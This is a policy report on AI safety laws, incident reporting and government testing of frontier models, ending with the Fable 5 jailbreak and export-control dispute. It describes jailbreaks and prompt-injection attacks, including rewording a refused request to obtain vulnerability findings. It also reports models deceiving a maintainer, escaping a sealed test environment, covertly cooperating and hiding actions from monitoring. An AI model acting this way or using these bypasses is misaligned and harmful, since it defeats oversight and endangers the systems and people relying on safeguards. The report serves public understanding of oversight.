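The summer 2026 accidents probably fell outside most of these requirements. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer rather than Anthropic. The break-ins during Irregular's tests would count only if the models had also deceived their developer. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to qualifying because the models had escaped a sealed environment, though an escape does not by itself amount to deception. The public learned of all these incidents because the organisations involved chose to disclose them.

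SB 53 protects employees who report such dangers and forbids contracts that prevent them from telling the authorities. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The staff of an outside testing firm probably do not qualify, although they may know just as much and may have signed strict nondisclosure agreements.

Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets government check their claims. So far, the law has relied more on trust than on verification, because a state office cannot tell from summaries whether a company ran the underlying tests well.

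On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The register must exist by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for auditors rather than a requirement to hire one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, recommends mandatory independent testing, but the state has not yet made it law.

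### New York drops an audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally went further than California's law. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit with a published report, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment replaced that text before it took effect, and the final version has no audit requirement. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It applies from 1 January 2027.

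New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the two laws require identical frameworks and release reports. Their wording differs slightly, in that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while a California framework need only describe how the company "approaches" it.

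The main differences concern timing and enforcement. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running that office. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name anyone who owns 5% or more of it. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

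That office could strengthen the law without new legislation, because it can write rules and consider requiring more reporting or publication where this would help safety and transparency. New York could use this power to require more detail about testing, such as the number of attempts and the access testers had. It is less clear whether the state could also use it to bring back a compulsory audit.

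### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois adopted an audit requirement just over three months after New York dropped its own. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its release reports, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones match New York's.

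The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* phases in its requirements. Release reports and incident reports become compulsory on 1 January 2027. The duty to have a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on the same date or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see one until well into 2028 or later.

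The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the law that covers frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal risk and honest statements. The report must describe any material departures, the reasons for them and how the company can improve. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

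The law does not require the auditor to test the model. If a framework promises a red-team exercise before release, the auditor would check that it took place and that the company considered the results. This would not establish whether the exercise was any good. An auditor could still decide to rerun a test to check a claim properly, since the company must provide everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit.

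Illinois does not license these auditors or keep a list of approved ones. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, show that it is competent, and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

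The law doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the company would surely count, but it is less clear whether a large commercial relationship, such as Accenture's use of Claude Code, would. Counting such relationships could make many big consulting firms ineligible to audit, while excluding them could let an auditor depend on its client for far more money than the audit fee.

To protect trade secrets or security, companies may ban note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on their premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law allows redactions even when those officials ask to see the report, so they may be unable to check the redacted parts unless the attorney general obtains them in a lawsuit.

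A company faces a fine for skipping the audit or failing to follow its own framework, but not for a bad audit alone. An audit might uncover a failure to follow the framework, so the report could give the attorney general much of the evidence for a case. That may encourage companies to choose a cautious auditor or write frameworks that are easy to follow.

### China and South Korea

China regulates public services more than the models behind them. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2025 national standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions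 and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to, and it submits the results to the internet regulator, which publishes a list of registered services. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights, so a high score is little evidence of whether the model could help with a weapon. A government framework published in September 2025 covers weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary.

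South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the Western laws. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any system that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and meets further criteria on how advanced and influential it is. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not require outside testers or public reports. Large foreign companies need a representative in South Korea to handle these duties. Fines for offences such as ignoring an order to correct a violation reach only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

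### Could Washington override the states?

The US Congress could override all three state laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for a single national law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

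An executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in force in December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to start on schedule. Any bill pending in Congress will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Pre-release testing remains voluntary at the federal level.

The states have prepared for a national law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California and New York can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

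OpenAI has backed the state approach. It calls the spread of matching state laws "reverse federalism" and sees them as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. It also wants Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. A large developer has good reason to prefer a national standard to 50 different laws, especially if it already publishes system cards that meet most of the requirements.

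### One model, six sets of rules

The laws compare as follows. The revenue threshold in the three American states is $500 million a year.

| Law | Who is covered | Testing required | Must outsiders take part? | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Not under the Act; yes for Code signatories, with exceptions | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Aug 2025; enforcement from Aug 2026 |
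| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above the revenue threshold | Whatever the company's framework promises | No | 15 days | $1 million | Jan 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Jan 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Yes, for a yearly compliance audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Jan 2027; framework and audit from Jan 2028 |
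| China's interim rules | Public services that could influence public opinion | Question sets with pass marks | No | Promptly, for illegal content | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | Aug 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems of at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Risk assessment throughout the system's life | No | None fixed | 30 million won | Jan 2026 |

Suppose an American company with revenue of $10 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in all these places on 1 March 2028. It has signed the EU Code, a partner runs the service in China, and the model meets South Korea's further criteria. If the laws have not changed by then, the company and its partner owe these documents:

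| When | Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notification | European Commission |
| Before release | Safety framework | The public, for the three states; the EU AI Office, in full |
| Before release | Statement of ownership and contacts | New York's new AI office; Illinois's emergency management agency |
| Before release | Security assessment and algorithm registration | China's internet regulator |
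| At release | Report on the model and its risk assessments | The public, for the three states |
| At release | Model Report, with evaluation results | EU AI Office |
| During the system's life | Results of risk assessment and safety work | South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Usually every three months | Summary of risks from the company's own use | California's emergency office; New York's AI office; Illinois's emergency management agency |
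| Every year | Audit report, with redactions | The public; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general |

The company can use one framework and one system card to satisfy all three states, provided that it gives Illinois the summaries in a machine-readable format. The same evaluations can supply most of the EU's Model Report, which may include details that the company has removed from the public version. The Chinese tests are largely separate. Only the Illinois audit and, unless an exception applies, the evaluations behind the EU report must involve outsiders.

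In June the company discovers that the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends mostly on harm, so the company may not owe the AI Office an incident report yet. If the model had also copied its own weights to an outside server, the Code would give the company five days to report it.

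In September, criminals use the model to wreck the control systems of a European power station, causing $200 million in damage. The Code gives the company two days to send the AI Office a first report. None of the three states would require one, because the damage is below $1 billion and nobody was hurt.

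## What do government bodies test themselves?

Government testers concentrate on hacking and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and they mostly rely on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily. The main testers are UK AISI in Britain and, in the United States, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI can force a developer to hand over a model or delay its launch. Other parts of the US government have stronger powers, such as export controls, which the government applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026.

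### Classified knowledge, but little legal power

Government testers can check some answers that private testers can't. American law treats most information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, so a tester without a security clearance can't reliably tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has the knowledge to check. It started assessing Claude in a secure environment in 2024 and later, without revealing any weapon designs, gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions from ordinary ones about reactors or nuclear medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, and reported that in a test on a few hundred artificial prompts it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

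Taxpayers pay government testers, who therefore have no contract with the developer to lose if they report problems. They are not completely independent, though. They need the developer's goodwill to see an unreleased model, and they depend on politicians for their budgets and jobs. Those politicians may want their own country's AI companies to look safe and foreign ones to look dangerous.

If a government tester has no legal powers, the developer can refuse a test, allow too few days for it, or launch before the results are in. Bad results change a release only if the developer acts on them or officials find another law to use.

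### The reporting duty of 2023

American developers were legally required to report red-team results for just under 15 months. President Biden imposed the requirement on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence and collect information from it.

Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights from theft, and how the models had performed in red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or find flaws in software. The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (the threshold California later adopted), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who wilfully withheld information that the Act required could face a $10,000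 fine and a year in prison.

The order was much weaker on the tests themselves. It told a government standards agency to write guidance on red-teaming, but it did not set pass marks or let officials stop a release. Some Republicans in Congress still thought Biden was stretching a defence production law to regulate software.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Presidents can issue or revoke executive orders without waiting for Congress.

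### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Biden administration also set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. These agreements did not depend on the 2023 order and survived its repeal. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025.

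On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the work would include evaluations before release and joint research. CAISI's older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers were supplying versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In June the White House pressed Meta to join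 as well, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

Most of those 40 evaluations are not public, but the published ones suggest that the work is useful. In January 2025 the institute described working with red-teamers from UK AISI to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing prompt injection attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, so a developer that tested only with existing attacks would have thought its agent far safer than it was.

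Later that year CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with a prompt injection to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, although CAISI had no legal power to require a fix.

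CAISI also tests foreign models, and it can do so without permission if the weights are public. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. A gap that wide is hard to dismiss, but CAISI chose the models and the jailbreak, and one of its tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to help ensure American dominance of international standards. It would therefore be useful for a tester outside the United States and China to repeat the comparison.

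(The centre's longer name dates from autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. CAISI officially became CAISSI, but its work is the same.)

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

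Control of the centre has moved closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press quoted critics who feared that officials might alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and regular publication would be the simplest protection against altered or buried findings, because a report is harder to bury when everyone knows it is due.

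### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed his own order on testing on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The testing provisions in Section 3 deal only with hacking.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They also had to choose a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the White House and others. This definition depends on what a model can do, whereas the state laws and the EU's AI Act start from the computing power used to train it.

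The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before criminals have the same tool. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might benefit from such access. The framework must also protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.

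The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may be much earlier than the public release. If a developer wants to give its new model to a group of banks on 1 May and to the public on 1 June, the government could start testing on 1 April, two months before the public launch. The Congressional Research Service also reads the order this way in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but Breaking Defense (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before publication.

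The section ends by ruling out any mandatory licence or permit for new models. A developer could therefore refuse to take part, or take part and release the model despite a worrying result.

Breaking Defense points out that developers cannot opt out of the benchmark, because the order directs the NSA to run it whether or not they cooperate. The NSA can do this for models it can buy or download, but it needs the developer's help to test a model before release, when testing can do the most good. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the arrangements could "harden into de facto compliance expectations", which seems likely. If most developers submit their models and one that doesn't is involved in a serious attack, its lawyers will have to explain why it didn't submit its model for a free government test.

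Ropes & Gray also calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The NSA has expertise that a civilian agency would struggle to match. But it also breaks into foreign computers, and a model that finds new software flaws could help it do so. The NSA might prefer to keep some of those flaws secret rather than have the suppliers fix them. The order partly addresses this by requiring limits on how the government uses the models, though the public can't tell how strict those limits are. It also sets up a separate clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate repairs.

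Another criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice matters commercially as well as for safety, since a bank with early access to the best tool for finding weaknesses would have an advantage over its competitors. The federation proposes published criteria and independent assessors.

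The focus on hacking also leaves a gap, because a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but on a budget of $10 million.

### A framework the public cannot read

The 60 days ended on Saturday 1 August. The following Monday, the White House invited AI companies to review the resulting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) notes that the US finalised the framework within weeks of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face and other organisations.

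*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported two weeks later that the White House had not published the framework. It was still hidden from the public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, although the companies could read these rules for testing their own products.

Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models on them, and the questions might reveal which attacks the NSA worries about. The framework needs much less secrecy, since a document explaining how a company applies, how long the government keeps a model and what happens after a bad result would give little help to a hacker. Even the threshold could be public in general terms. OpenAI publishes the scores at which its biology tests cause concern without publishing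 all the questions.

The secrecy has led to a lawsuit seeking disclosure. Such lawsuits are usually brought under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. The exemptions for properly classified information and for companies' confidential business information could apply here. Even then, an agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, which makes publication of at least the procedural sections more likely. The Act does not cover the president's closest staff, so a case could also depend on which office holds the document.

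Until the framework's text is public, outsiders cannot know whether a developer must tell customers that it skipped the test, whether the NSA gives reasons when it designates a model, or whether anyone checks that a developer fixed the problems the government found.

### How UK AISI tests safeguards

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023. It has no more legal power than CAISI, but it has a budget of about $80 million a year and publishes far more. It tests what models can do, how they behave when working on their own, and whether their safeguards hold.

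For a safeguards test, the developer gives the institute's experts access to the protected model and often to internal details that customers never see. The experts look for jailbreaks and report them. The developer then makes changes and may ask them to try again. In 2025, for example, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI responded to some by retraining classifiers or repairing the software around the model.

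UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in spring 2026 shows the value and limits of this work. The institute's experts took six hours to find the universal jailbreak described earlier, which also worked when the model carried out a long task as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not confirm that the final version stopped the attack, because the version it received had a configuration fault.

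A typical criminal would probably need longer than these specialists did. The unfinished check is more troubling. A regulator with power over the launch could have delayed it until a correctly configured version was ready, but UK AISI could only report the problem.

The institute also depends on a fairly small staff. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported that several employees had taken leave because of stress as AI development sped up. Fatigue may make mistakes more likely, and the institute's accident in July 2026 showed that mistakes in this work can be serious.

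### Which government gets a model first?

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Koopman, writing in City AM, quotes a senior US official as saying that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models. The official said Washington had asked for this "because they're American companies" and described this as the existing policy for every new frontier model.

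The stated reason makes some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation with access increases the chance of a leak, and the US government may want to repair its own networks first. But British networks run much of the same software. Delaying a competent ally's tests also delays its repairs, and may leave flaws that affect both countries undiscovered.

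Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said comparable American organisations had received access, and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among US companies. Anthropic said the model was available only to US organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. The American request is the most likely reason UK AISI did not receive the model, although Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber tests after the summer's accidents.

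OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September. This is consistent with the official's account, since the request concerned the order of the tests and the US government may have gone first. Going second can still amount to being refused access when little time is left before launch. If American agencies used the full 30 days and the developer launched a week later, UK AISI would have at most a week to test the model.

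On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the policy, so American developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, repeated the report and added that neither the administration nor the two companies had immediately commented. The policy is known to have prevented UK AISI from testing one major model before release. The reversal does not guarantee access to the next one, because developers can still refuse and the White House can change its mind again. In June, White House officials gave Britain "zero chance" of an exemption from the restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026).

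Other governments have had to wait longer for access. The same week that the *Financial Times* reported the Mythos 5.1 decision, Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5. The AI Office's legal powers may not help much before a launch, since the AI Act mostly governs models already on the European market.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for the security researchers who defend networks. The American order mainly serves the government and the defenders. It does not guarantee access for evaluators such as METR or SecureBio, which have to make their own arrangements with developers. If the government is entitled to see each model first, these evaluators could have less time to test it.

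### What has the new task force done about testing?

President Trump announced a federal task force on AI at the start of October, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He had signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply with the accord.

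The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

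The task force has not announced any testing programme of its own. Its most relevant project is a system that will let developers warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is in charge of building it. Days before the meeting, the task force told companies that they must report security incidents, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Its first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test.

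A good reporting system could improve government tests. If several developers reported similar jailbreaks, CAISI could check whether other developers' models had the same weakness. But developers may be reluctant to report unflattering findings without a clear legal duty, and the task force has not said which law would allow it to punish a company that didn't report. The 2023 order, by contrast, relied on the Defense Production Act.

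### How far governments hire private testers

Governments also buy some of the expertise they lack. In 2025 the European Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with AI safety, divided into six lots that included weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its AI Office now pays METR, among other organisations, for technical assistance. Such contracts give a small office access to specialists it might not be able to recruit at civil service salaries.

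UK AISI relies more on its own researchers but has worked with private testers since it began. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, brought in Faculty, the security firm Trail of Bits and the team that later became METR. UK AISI also hosted Gray Swan's 2025 contest, which gave it far more attackers than it could have hired.

American arrangements are less clear. CAISI's mission includes voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, but neither its published mission nor Executive Order 14409 mentions paying firms to run tests. In February 2025 the centre's predecessor chose Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, as its first approved outside evaluator. Developers could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale, which would give Scale a conflict of interest when testing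 models from Meta or its competitors.

Faculty's position has changed similarly, because Anthropic now pays it to red-team Claude. If UK AISI hired Faculty to test the same model, the government would be relying on a firm with a financial interest in pleasing Anthropic.

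## What happened when the US government acted on a jailbreak report?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. Officials accused Anthropic of neglecting a security risk, while Anthropic said the researchers had obtained only what weaker models would also provide, and there was no agreed way to settle the dispute.

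### The tests before release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use Mythos 5, through a programme called Project Glasswing. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

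Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Participants in its bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. The US government and UK AISI also attacked the safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) put the total testing time at thousands of hours.

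UK AISI got further than the other testers. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on release day that the team had developed a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes also worked when the model was carrying out a task as an agent. Anthropic mentioned the institute's progress in its release announcement and warned that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It hoped to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to find that it could catch attackers first. To help with this, it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

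### From release to shutdown

Another public claim of a jailbreak came within two days of the release. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reports that a researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about hacking and chemistry. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable's safety systems.

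The government acted on a different report, which came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' findings, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved their decision to cut off access (Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

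The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. A person close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and officials had not objected.

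Anthropic received the formal directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos anywhere in the world. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

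### What Amazon found

Anthropic published its fullest account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. Those models therefore provided the same help but lacked Fable's weakness, since a user doesn't need to jailbreak a model that already allows the request.

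These comparisons are strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because someone might have used it to find harder flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos could detect. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). To settle the question, a tester would have to try the technique on hard, undiscovered flaws and publish the success rate.

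Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request. She believed she was the only outside expert who had. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of the work. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when they worded the request differently, in a way programmers do every day. The researchers then needed several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

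Moussouris concluded that this "should never have triggered an export control". Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works, so a model that refused such requests would be much less useful to them. She said the scripts tested fixes, while Anthropic acknowledged that one piece of code demonstrated an exploit. Both may be describing the same output, since testing a fix often requires triggering the original flaw.

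Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, which is a reason for some caution, but she told *The Atlantic* that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the body she was criticising. CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They had not read the report, so their support is better evidence of how useful they found the model than of what the report showed.

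### The government's reasons

Officials objected to Anthropic's response as much as to the jailbreak. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had led to the controls. Several Fox Business sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI testing. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

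Anthropic disputes this. A person close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was available. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The person close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

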